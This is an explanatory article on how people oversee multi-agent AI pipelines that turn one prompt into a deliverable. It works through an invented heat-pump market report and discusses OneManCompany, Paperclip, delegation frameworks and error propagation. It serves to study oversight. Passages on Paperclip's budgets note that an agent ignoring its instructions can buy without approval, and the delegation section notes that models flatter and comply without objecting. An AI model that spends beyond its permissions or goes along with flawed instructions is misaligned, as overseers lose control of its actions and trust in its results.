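# Human oversight of AI agent pipelines that turn one prompt into a finished deliverable

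## What a single-prompt pipeline is and what oversight means in it

A single-prompt pipeline is a system of AI agents that turns one written instruction into a finished product without further human input. The product may be a market report, a working program or an engineering design. The system breaks the job into parts, assigns them to separate agents and combines the results. Human oversight includes whatever people do to find out what the system is doing, judge its work, and change or stop it when something is wrong. Most of the problems of overseeing a pipeline arise because it runs without needing anyone between the prompt and the product, which leaves no obvious point at which to check it.

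### The parts and the stages of a run

The basic unit of a pipeline is the agent, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The model is usually a large language model, and it acts through tools, which *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes as callable functions for fetching data or performing a task.

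A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its context (the text it can draw on at a given moment), runs its tools and ends the run. Some researchers call the harness a scaffold. Because the harness is ordinary code, a rule written there holds regardless of what the model writes. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a November 2026 event where David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, recommended enforcing the core steps of a workflow in code, keeping them out of the prompt, and rejecting any tool call that skips a step.

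In a pipeline, one agent, the orchestrator, plans the project, assigns the subtasks and assembles the results. The other agents are specialists, also called subagents, each created or recruited for one kind of subtask. In Intent, an open-source orchestration system that Clement Pang presented at the same event, a specialist is a set of standing instructions for how an agent behaves, so a specialist need not be a different model. A handoff passes instructions or results from one agent to another. The trace is the full record of the run (messages, tool calls and their results), and the deliverable is the finished product that reaches the person who wrote the prompt.

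In an invented example, a manager at a company that makes heat pumps types one prompt asking for a report that recommends whether to enter the Polish market, along with a spreadsheet containing a five-year forecast.

That request is the brief, and it contains only a goal and two file types. Unless the manager attaches company documents, the system has no other information about what she wants. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an essay for software engineers, Osmani (2026) calls for a fuller brief. He says every run should start from a contract that fixes the goal, the scope, the non-goals, the permissions, the stopping condition, the evidence, the budget, and who gets involved when something needs a person.

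The orchestrator then plans the job, dividing it into market size and competitors, subsidies and regulation, a financial forecast, and the writing. It also has to decide what the brief left unclear. For example, "enter" could mean selling through a Polish distributor or building a factory, which would lead to entirely different forecasts. Suppose the orchestrator chooses a distributor.

In the next stage, recruitment, the orchestrator sets up a market researcher with web search, a financial analyst with a spreadsheet and a code tool, and an editor. (Other systems pick specialists from a catalogue.) During execution, the market researcher reads dozens of web pages and condenses them into a page of findings. The financial analyst receives only that page, takes a growth rate from it and builds the forecast. At integration, the orchestrator collects the pieces, the editor turns them into one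 document in a consistent voice, and an agent should check that the figures in the text match those in the spreadsheet. At delivery, the pipeline hands over two files.

If nobody checks the intermediate steps, the manager sees only her own prompt, perhaps a progress indicator, and then the two files. She doesn't see the web pages that the researcher set aside, or that the growth rate was passed along in a single line of a handoff. She may not notice that anyone chose between a distributor and a factory. The trace records all of this, but it can easily be many times longer than the report, which reads smoothly because the editor's job was to make it do so.

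### Where a person can stand

A person can approve steps, in which case the run stops at chosen points until she answers. Luo and Leon-Garcia include such points in their model of an application, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. She can also watch the run, which continues unless she interrupts it, so her silence counts as consent. Or she can act only at the start and the end, writing a good brief and then accepting or rejecting the deliverable. Only this last role leaves the pipeline strictly single-prompt. The other two give her some control but sacrifice some of the convenience that made the pipeline attractive.

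Graded scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles, through the car industry's levels of automated driving, and then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for AI agents. Those five differ from the others in that they describe the user's role. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They illustrate it by giving one agent, with the same model and tools, a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The request calls for a research report, so the illustration applies almost unchanged to the heat-pump case.

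| Level and user role | How the report gets made | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches, summarises and completes code | Everything |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent edit one plan and divide the tasks | Everything, including taking over the agent's part |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user about direction and sources | The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
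| 4. Approver | The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments; it stops for logins, access keys, consequential actions and the report's format | The answers to the agent's requests |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report, with data analysis and figures | Nothing, apart from an emergency off-switch; the user can read activity logs |

The three human roles fit this ladder only roughly. Approving steps is mostly level 4, although Feng and colleagues place reviewing the plan before work starts at levels 2 and 3. Watching with the power to interrupt has no level of its own. A consultant can pause the agent and have earlier work redone, but an observer can only shut everything down. It matters a great deal to the manager whether she can send the market researcher back for better sources or must end the whole run. Judging the start and the end resembles level 5 during the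 run, but someone who set acceptance criteria in advance and can reject a report that misses them has a power beyond the observer's off-switch.

Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request to an agent, which can be another agent. The market researcher's user is the orchestrator, so the researcher may consult its user constantly, as a level 3 agent should, while the manager remains an observer of the whole pipeline. Anyone who calls a pipeline "level 3" should therefore say which user they mean. Osmani, addressing a related problem from the engineering side, separates two things that a single number would combine: how far one agent may go alone, and how many agents run at once and who coordinates them.

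*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, who suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as systems approach general intelligence. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy but deny that it determines it, since a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Their view is more useful for oversight because it treats a missing checkpoint as someone's decision. They also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a benchmark without help. If it misses the pass mark, it tries again with a user approving and rejecting its actions, then with the user advising it, and so on with increasing involvement. Its level is determined by the least involvement it needs to pass.

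They argue that if one click of approval is all that separates a level 4 agent from a dangerous result, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent, which needs no click. How much an approval reduces the risk depends on what the person did before giving it.

### Reviewing and intervening

Oversight can mean review or intervention, and a person can easily do one without the other. Review means forming a judgement about a plan, an action or a product. Intervention means changing the run by editing the plan, refusing an action, sending work back or stopping everything. For example, someone reading the logs of a level 5 agent can review its work but can change nothing except by shutting it off. A person who shuts an agent off because the bill looks high has intervened without reviewing anything.

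Both need information, time, competence and authority, but they need different kinds of each.

To review the Polish forecast, the manager needs the sources, formulas and assumptions, not just the pipeline's own account of its work. Osmani lists "summary substitution", in which the agent's summary replaces the review, among the standard ways teams go wrong. To intervene, she needs to know which parts of the run are finished, what depends on them, and whether the pipeline has already sent anything outside the company, such as an email to a distributor.

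Overseers need time to read the work and time to intervene before the next step makes an error harder to correct. Agents leave little time to intervene. On tasks that they complete successfully, they are typically several times faster than human experts, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If the manager spots the distributor assumption while the plan is on her screen, she changes one line. If she spots it an hour later, she has to redo the forecast and most of the report.

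To be competent, a reviewer must know the subject, here Polish subsidies and cash-flow forecasting. An intervener must also know how the system takes correction, for instance whether a comment to the orchestrator reaches the analyst. Their authority differs too. A reviewer needs access to the trace and a judgement that others take into account, while an intervener needs the technical permission to halt or redirect the run and enough standing in the company to use it. A junior employee told to "keep an eye on it" may have the permission without the standing.

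Researchers are only starting to learn how people divide this work in practice. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents and found at least four forms of oversight: configuring the agent before prompting it, planning with it, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. Earlier research had largely overlooked the first two, which happen before the agent starts work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. They were heavy users, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers, so they are too small and narrow a group to show how common each habit is. Their situation is probably close to the favourable case for oversight, because they know the subject and have tests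 to help them check the work, whereas someone reviewing a market-entry report has no test suite.

### From 2023 to the end of 2026

The idea took its present form in 2023. AutoGPT, an open-source program released that spring, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop in which the model proposed its own next step towards a goal. By default the user had to authorise each step, but a "continuous" mode let the program run without approval, so from the beginning users could choose between approving steps and only watching. MetaGPT and ChatDev, from later that year, imitated a software company by dividing the work among agents in roles such as product manager, programmer and tester. Both turned a short description into a program, but they were demonstrations more than dependable tools.

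Models have improved enormously since. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is often misread. METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve for each agent that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. By 2026 the best measured 50% horizons exceeded ten hours, and horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2023, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). The tasks were becoming too short for the models, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added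 tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A ten-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them, so it does not mean that an agent can work unattended for ten hours. It also does not mean that the agent is reliable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that horizons at 80% success are several times shorter than at 50%. METR gives the example of an older model, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. It would help an overseer to know beforehand which third a given job belongs to.

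The heat-pump report also differs from the tasks behind the number. METR's main suite consists of self-contained jobs with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style horizons inferred from a general capability index are 33 times longer, at 80% success, than those in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than those in Google's.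 He is criticising extrapolation, so his result does not refute METR's measurements. Like the other two results, though, it suggests that a pipeline that does very well on checkable work may produce a market report that a competent analyst would send back.

The best-known figures on what organisations let agents do, as distinct from what agents can do, come from *Measuring Agents in Production*. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or in pilots. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68% said that their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes (the main text of the paper has "fewer than 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. In the heat-pump run, the market researcher would pass ten steps before it finished researching subsidies. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence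 of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. These limits were deliberate, meant to make systems with unreliable parts behave reliably.

These figures are old for this field. The survey ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025, and the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now several generations old. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not fixed rates.

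Practice has clearly moved on since then, at least among the keenest users. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour coding run by OpenAI's Codex and workflows in Anthropic's Claude Code that lasted several days. Osmani, writing in July 2026, describes the frontier as management by exception, in which a manager agent dispatches workers, checks and retries their output, and brings in a person only under set conditions. He also relays an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which people made some 70% of the planning decisions and Claude about 80% of the execution decisions. People were therefore still in charge of direction, which they are not in a single-prompt pipeline. All of this evidence concerns software, and much of it comes from enthusiasts. It shows that agents can now go far past ten steps, but only a repeat of the survey could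 show what share of deployed agents do.

Practitioners now disagree about whether to use a team of specialist agents. Pang organises agents like a company, though in his system the model now decides whether to use specialists at all. Cramer advises against giving agents roles to play. At Sentry, a single agent takes on nearly every kind of job, and he treats it like an intern who is given work and comes back when blocked or done. Its questions and finished changes go to an inbox for people to respond to, and Wroblewski reports Cramer saying that human attention is now the limiting factor.

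## How the pipeline divides the project and hires specialists

A pipeline that uses a team of agents has to divide the job into parts and assign each part to an agent before the research starts. These choices limit what the deliverable can contain. If no subtask covers the cost of training Polish installers, for instance, the heat-pump report will probably leave it out, however good the specialists are.

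OneManCompany (OMC), an open-source system from researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, University College London and the University of Liverpool, is a useful case because its design makes these choices explicit. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents OMC as a company with one human, the CEO, who types the prompt. The company starts with four agents: a human resources (HR) manager, an executive assistant, a chief operating officer and a chief sales officer. The executive assistant and the chief operating officer share the work of an orchestrator.

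### From the prompt to a task tree

The prompt becomes the root of a tree. The agent responsible for the root splits it into subtasks, and the owner of any subtask can split it again, until each remaining piece is small enough for one agent. Each task has a description, an owner, a status, a result and a running cost. Some links between tasks show which task was split from which, and others set the order of work. For example, the financial analyst cannot begin the Polish forecast until another agent has accepted the market research. The software rejects any link that would create a loop, because the tasks in it would wait for each other indefinitely.

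At each point the supervising agent can split a task, assign it, recruit a new agent, accept or reject a result, or restart the project with a revised strategy. Yu and colleagues write this choice as π(T) = σ, where T is the current tree, σ is the sequence of actions to take next, and π is the policy that picks it. They compare the process to Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, but acknowledge that the likeness is only structural. A game program can try out a move in simulation, whereas OMC's agents do the actual work and find out afterwards whether the split was a good one. The policy π is a language model that bases its choice on the state of the project, the agents' profiles and their past performance, so the formula does not make the division of the job any better than the supervising agent's judgement.

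The tree also changes as the work proceeds, because the system looks for a new way to divide the parent task when a reviewer rejects a result. The plan that the manager read at the start may therefore not be the one that produced her report.

### What a hired agent consists of

OMC calls each agent an employee and builds it from two parts. The "Talent" is a portable package of prompts, role, working principles, tools and skills. The "Container" is the software that runs the Talent, much like the harness described earlier. It can be a session of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, an agent built with the LangGraph library, or a script. The same Talent can run in different Containers, which lets agents from different families work on one project.

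When no employee has a skill the project needs, the HR agent searches a marketplace called the Talent Market and ranks candidates by skill match and community ratings. The candidates come from three sources. People upload complete agent packages, which other users review. An AI engine assembles agents from skills it finds on the web, for fields that nobody has covered yet. Employees that have done well can also return to the market with their refined profiles, a process that Yu and colleagues call internal promotion.

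The paper's appendix divides the supply of Talents differently, into three groups. The first consists of established open-source agents, repackaged and tested on reference tasks. Each agent in the second starts as a persona, a written description of a specialist with no tools attached, and software then searches a skills marketplace for matching tools. For the third, the system writes the persona as well. About 80% of a shortlist comes from the first two groups and about 20% from the third, whose agents have had no community review.

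Yu and colleagues offer the market as a remedy for "capability hallucination", where an agent's skills exist only in the prompt that describes them. It looks like a partial remedy, since a persona agent starts as such a prompt and gets its tools by automated matching. A candidate titled "Central European energy analyst" could be only a confidently worded prompt and a search tool. The manager can check where each candidate came from before she picks one, but her expertise is in heat pumps, not in evaluating agent packages.

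That choice is the only decision that OMC's hiring process reserves for a person. Yu and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, because they describe one case study as running with no human intervention after the prompt. The user may also redirect the plan, add requirements during the run or order another round, but the system does not wait for the user to do so.

An agent may be working from rather different instructions a few months after the manager chooses it. After each project, the chief operating officer agent turns the team's self-assessments into feedback that changes each agent's working principles, and into standard procedures that the software gives to agents on later projects. The HR agent reviews each participant every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on a performance improvement plan. A person approves each hire, but the system automatically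 removes an agent that fails once more while on the plan.

### When a task counts as done

When an agent finishes a task, it marks the task as completed, but dependent tasks stay locked until a supervising agent accepts the result. The reviewer is usually the owner of the parent task or the chief operating officer agent. After three rounds of review, the decision goes to a higher supervisor. A task that runs longer than an hour fails, and the project pauses when it exceeds its budget. Users can change all these limits.

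Acceptance then travels up the tree. A task with no subtasks is resolved once a reviewer has accepted it, and a parent task is resolved when all of its subtasks are:

resolved(parent) = resolved(subtask 1) AND resolved(subtask 2) AND … AND resolved(subtask n)

This rule stops the system from silently dropping a subtask, but it doesn't cover subtasks that nobody created. The software also promotes a parent task automatically once its parts are resolved, so the heat-pump report would count as finished once the market size, subsidies, forecast and text had each been accepted, even if together they didn't answer the question. Yu and colleagues formally guarantee that every round of work stops within a bounded time and cost, as long as the models and tools respect the time limit, but a round may stop because it failed.

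In one OMC case study, a user asked for a street-fighting game and gave the email address of a human evaluator. One agent drew the characters and another built the game. The evaluator found that the drawings had not been cut properly into separate frames, so the characters displayed wrongly. Under OMC's rule, the second agent could start only after a supervisor accepted the artwork, so an agent had presumably reviewed and approved the drawings. After receiving the evaluator's feedback, the system created a new skill for slicing images, gave it to the artist agent and redid the work.

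### What the benchmark measured

Yu and colleagues tested OMC on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects from more than 20 domains. For each project, OMC received a product requirements document once, with no feedback, and scripts tested the finished program. Its success rate was 84.67%, against 69.19% for the best baseline, a minimal agent running Claude 4.5, and 56.65% for Claude Code on its own. The 50 projects cost $345.59, or about $6.91 each.

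That is a strong score, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the organisation. OMC's specialists ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the baselines include neither that model working alone nor another multi-agent system. No costs are given for the baselines. Yu and colleagues did not rerun the test with the review step or the hiring step removed. The HR agent recruited an engineer, an architect and a code reviewer at the start of the first project, so the benchmark seems to have tested one small team on 50 jobs much more than it tested recruitment. The architect and the reviewer came from the same open collection that supplies most of the market's personas.

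PRDBench also gives the system a detailed specification. The manager's one-line brief is closer to the request in another case study, where a user asked for three research ideas and a survey of research on "world models" for robotics. Three specialists produced 17 documents in under an hour for $16.26. Yu and colleagues checked the citations by hand, which they could do because it is their field, and found that every cited paper was real. One of the specialists also wrote the acceptance criteria. In the heat-pump case, such criteria would be the manager's best means of control if she wrote them herself.

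### Fixed roles, temporary subagents and Paperclip

OMC is at the flexible end of a range, and MetaGPT and ChatDev, the simulated software companies from 2023, are at the fixed end. Their developers wrote the roles as prompts in advance, and work passes through them in a set order. A user can therefore read every role before the first run and knows that later runs will use the same ones. The drawback is that a product manager, a programmer and a tester are a poor fit for a project on the Polish heating market.

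Many newer systems create specialists when they need them instead of keeping a permanent set. In Claude Code, for example, the main agent can start a subagent by writing it a task. The subagent works in its own context and returns a result. This is quick and avoids searching a marketplace, but nobody can vet the specialist beforehand because it does not exist until the main agent describes it. The subagent also gets most of its information about the job from that description.

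Paperclip, an open-source project, uses the same company metaphor as OMC but assigns the titles differently. Its CEO is an agent, and the human user is the board. In March 2026, Paperclip advertised itself as orchestration for "zero-human companies". By August, it called itself, more modestly, an app for managing agents at work. The later description better fits its documentation, which gives the human quite a lot to do.

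The user sets a goal. At its next "heartbeat", a scheduled wake-up, the CEO agent proposes a strategy. According to Paperclip's *Approvals* guide, it cannot start any tasks until the user accepts that strategy. The CEO then hands tasks to the agents below it. Paperclip's *Building Your Org Structure* describes the organisation chart as a strict tree in which every agent has exactly one manager. Manager agents split their tasks further and review the work of their own reports. Paperclip's *Delegation* guide tells users, "You only interact with the CEO". In the heat-pump manager's case, another agent, perhaps a "head of finance", would judge the forecast. She could open that task and look, but she would not be required to.

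To hire a specialist, a manager agent submits a request with the new agent's name, role, technical configuration, budget and place in the chart. The user approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires* describes this approval step as optional for each company. When it is off, agents' hires take effect at once, without going to the user. A company that the user imports keeps its own approval setting.

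Paperclip's budgets issue a warning when an agent has used 80% of its monthly allowance and pause it at 100%. They count only the costs that Paperclip records. According to its *Product · Budgets* page, runs that use a flat-rate subscription login are recorded as $0, so they don't count toward the limit. A cap also takes effect only after the agent has spent the money. To stop a particular purchase in advance, Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* recommends writing a rule into the agent's instructions, because Paperclip has no code that can detect when an agent is about to buy something. Such code would have to monitor every way an agent could spend. The guide acknowledges that a model that ignores its instructions can buy without approval, and the cap then limits the loss. Cramer, in the talk described earlier, would want this kind of rule in code rather than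 in the prompt.

### Delegation hands over more than work

Dividing a job into tasks is only one part of delegating it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, clear intent and some basis for trust. The framework is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment with it, but several of its ideas come from research on human organisations and fit the heat-pump run well.

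Verifiability is how much effort and money it takes to check a result. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system keep splitting any task it cannot check until every piece matches an available test, which they call "contract-first decomposition". This works for the forecast's formulas, which software can test, and for the subsidy rates, which an agent can compare with the official page. It does not work for the growth rate in year four or for the recommendation. However finely the orchestrator splits "should we enter Poland?", the answer still depends on a judgement about how much risk this company ought to take. An orchestrator required to create only checkable subtasks could even omit the question and deliver only a set of facts.

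Reversibility is easier to apply. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. An agent can discard a draft to a Polish distributor, but once it sends the letter, a potential partner knows the company is interested, and its competitors may know too. An orchestrator may classify "ask three distributors for their terms" as ordinary research. The framework calls for stricter limits on actions that can't be undone, including a halt until a person gives new authorization.

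The span of control is the number of subordinates that one manager can supervise properly. The heat-pump manager might keep up with an orchestrator and three specialists. If the market researcher then starts a subagent for each of Poland's 16 provinces, she can't keep up, and the orchestrator may struggle too. Tomašev and colleagues want to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, and they expect the answer to vary with the field and the consequences of a mistake. In Paperclip and OMC, the number looks small because the user mostly deals with one or two agents at the top. The agents below that level still need supervision, which agents provide.

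The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation and means a difference in rank or experience so steep that it hinders communication. The senior person leaves things out, assuming the junior knows them, and the junior is reluctant to object. If the orchestrator gives the analyst a growth rate of 30% with no source or dates, the analyst could reply that a single good year is a poor basis for a five-year forecast. But developers train models to follow instructions, and models tend to flatter and agree, so the analyst may well build the spreadsheet without objecting.

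A related idea is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in current AI systems, safety training and the system's instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with any request inside it. "Profile five Polish distributors" is well inside, so the researcher profiles them, the analyst uses their profit margins, the editor writes it all up, and no agent asks whether the manager wanted a distributor in the first place. In a longer chain, such a mismatch can pass through more agents. Tomašev and colleagues would build in some friction, so that an agent recognises an ambiguous request and either challenges it or asks a person. This seems right, though each question makes the pipeline a little less convenient for the manager.

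### What goes missing on the way down

The brief gets narrower at every handoff. The manager asks whether her company should enter the Polish market. The orchestrator asks the market researcher to estimate the market's size and profile the distributors. The researcher then starts a subagent to list the distributors and their revenues. Every agent did what it was told, but the subagent's task no longer allows the answer that the company should stay out of Poland.

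Permissions should pass down the same chain, with each agent handing on only the part of its access that a subtask needs, a rule Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. An orchestrator that can open the company's finance folder should give the analyst read access to unit costs and give the market researcher no access. OMC has a version of this rule. Its tool registry grants tools by role, explicit permission and ownership, and an agent can send email only if its profile allows it. Even so, the manager made only one grant, to the system as a whole, and software or agents made the others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a further layer of permissions to control which agents can grant access, because an agent that is competent at market research may be a poor judge of whether another agent deserves it.

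Agents that no person chose also make decisions. The subagent with the list of distributors has to decide which firms are big enough to include, and that may determine which partners the report recommends. OMC's user chooses her specialists, but from a ranking made by the HR agent, which came with the software. When Paperclip's approval switch is off, manager agents pick their own staff. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as delegating the act of delegation, and they doubt that a user can reasonably be expected to audit an agent several links down the chain. In their scheme, each agent checks the one directly below it and passes up a signed report. The manager would then have the orchestrator's report that the researcher had checked the subagent, which is better than nothing but much less informative than seeing the list.

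### Whether more agents do better work

All this might be worthwhile if teams reliably beat a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using 260 configurations that combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and computational budgets. One arrangement was a single agent. In the "centralised" arrangement, an orchestrator directed subagents, as in most pipelines. In the "independent" one, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the other two, agents could talk to each other, with an orchestrator in one and without one in the other.

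The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team replaced it. On the finance benchmark, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | With independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (work of an entry-level analyst) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
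| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

An orchestrator with subagents was clearly better than one agent on only one of six benchmarks. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and very large losses.

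Kim and colleagues looked at the traces to find out why. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The multi-agent team had one agent research the recipe, which takes only a moment to look up, and a second check the inventory, which every agent could see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The messages between them used up budget that a single agent would have used for reasoning. In the finance tasks, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while others covered regulatory news and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined the findings. Whether the parts of the job could proceed separately mattered more than how hard the job was. Finance Agent and PlanCraft, the benchmarks at the two extremes, have almost the same score on the study's measure of complexity.

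They also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. The case for a team therefore weakens as models improve. There were exceptions. On Workbench, where a single agent scored 62.9%, agents that debated with each other improved on that by 5.6%. On Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored below the threshold, adding an orchestrator made results much worse. The statistical model behind the threshold picks the best way to organise the agents for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is less reliable for predicting how well a job will go.

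The study has two limits. First, its strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the frontier. If the 45% pattern holds, teams will be less useful on the same tasks with newer models, though people also give newer models harder tasks. Second, Kim and colleagues varied how agents communicate and left specialisation as a separate question. A specialist with access to Polish tax records might contribute something that another copy of the same general agent would not. The study therefore refutes the idea that more agents are better in general, but leaves open whether adding well-equipped specialists helps. It also makes OMC's 15-point lead harder to attribute to organisation alone, since no team in the study beat a single agent at fixing software when budgets were matched. However, PRDBench tasks are whole projects, which may be easier to divide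 than repairs.

In the heat-pump job, three agents can research market size, competitors and subsidies at the same time, as in the finance benchmark, because these are separate subjects. The forecast depends on all three, and the recommendation depends on the forecast, so splitting those later steps among agents risks the kind of loss the Minecraft teams suffered. The evidence favours an orchestrator that assigns the research to several agents, then gives all the findings to one agent to build the forecast and write the report. The manager would also have fewer handoffs to check.

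## How errors enter and spread through delegated subtasks

Dividing a job into many subtasks also gives it many chances to go wrong. Suppose the heat-pump job has 20 subtasks, each comes out right 98% of the time, and a mistake in one has no effect on the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so roughly one report in three has at least one faulty part. In general, if n independent subtasks each succeed with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ. For the whole report to be right 95% of the time, each subtask would need a success rate of about 99.7%, which is hard for a language model reading web pages to achieve.

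If a check after each subtask repairs half of the errors and never spoils a correct result, the error rate per subtask falls from 2% to 1%. The chance of a faultless report then rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the check repaired nine errors in ten, the chance would rise to about 96%.

### Why independence fails

In a real pipeline, the subtasks affect each other. The agents often run on the same model, so they are prone to the same misreadings. They also work from one plan, so a wrong assumption in it reaches all of them. Later agents then build on earlier agents' output.

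Even when errors depend on one another, the 67% holds if 98% is each subtask's chance of being right when everything before it was right. If 98% is instead an average over all runs, and errors cluster in the same few runs, more reports are faultless. In the extreme case where all 20 subtasks fail together or not at all, 98% of reports are faultless. Dependence has its largest effect on the damage in the remaining runs, where one error can spoil the forecast, the text and the recommendation at once. It also weakens the checks, because a checker that runs on the worker's model, or is given only the worker's notes, may miss the same errors the worker made. The 82% is therefore probably too high.

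In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared errors given to a single agent with errors shared among agents. They ran six multi-agent workflows on three open Qwen models and inserted factual errors into questions whose answers require several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When the same error reached every agent that received the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The size of the drop also depended on the workflow's design. With one of the models, a shared error cut the accuracy of a "mesh" workflow from 38% to 8%, but a workflow with rounds of feedback fell only from 34% to 28%.

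Agents that work from the orchestrator's plan all start with any mistake in it, whereas a mistake by one market researcher reaches other agents when the researcher passes it on.

### One wrong number in the heat-pump report

Suppose a web page reports that Poland has 500,000 heat pumps installed in homes and that 80,000 were sold last year (both figures are invented). While condensing dozens of pages into one, the market research agent writes "market size: 500,000 units a year". It has mistaken the installed units for annual sales, which makes the market look about six times too big.

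The financial analyst works only from the researcher's page and assumes that the company can win 2% of the market by year five, which gives 10,000 units instead of the correct 1,600. At €5,000 each, the forecast shows revenue of €50 million instead of €8 million, even though every formula in the spreadsheet is correct. The editor then writes about "a market of half a million units a year". When an agent compares the text with the spreadsheet, the figures match, because both come from the same line of the researcher's notes. The summary, which the manager reads first, recommends entering Poland.

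However, the researcher's page also profiles a distributor that sold 9,000 units last year and has 11% of the market, which implies total sales of about 82,000 units. The analyst had both figures but no instruction to check the market size against them.

### Where errors start in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of history in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that require tools and web research. In 29 of the 88, the system was Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, where a manager agent assembles a group of named experts for each question. Both systems resemble a single-prompt pipeline quite closely. The remaining seven runs come from a mixed collection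 that includes software projects.

A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each trace, reading it in full and filling in 38 fields. It recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, the path the error took, any evidence against it, and the controls that might have caught it. For each event, it had to cite a specific step or line so that readers can check it.

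The study's most obvious weakness is that no person annotated the same runs with the same form. The closest comparison is with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the start of the error at that step in 40 of 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier answer may still be consistent with the human label, because a plan often contained the wrong assumption before any agent acted on it. The labels for the kind of error were the hardest to assign, and Wang and colleagues say a human check might well change some of them.

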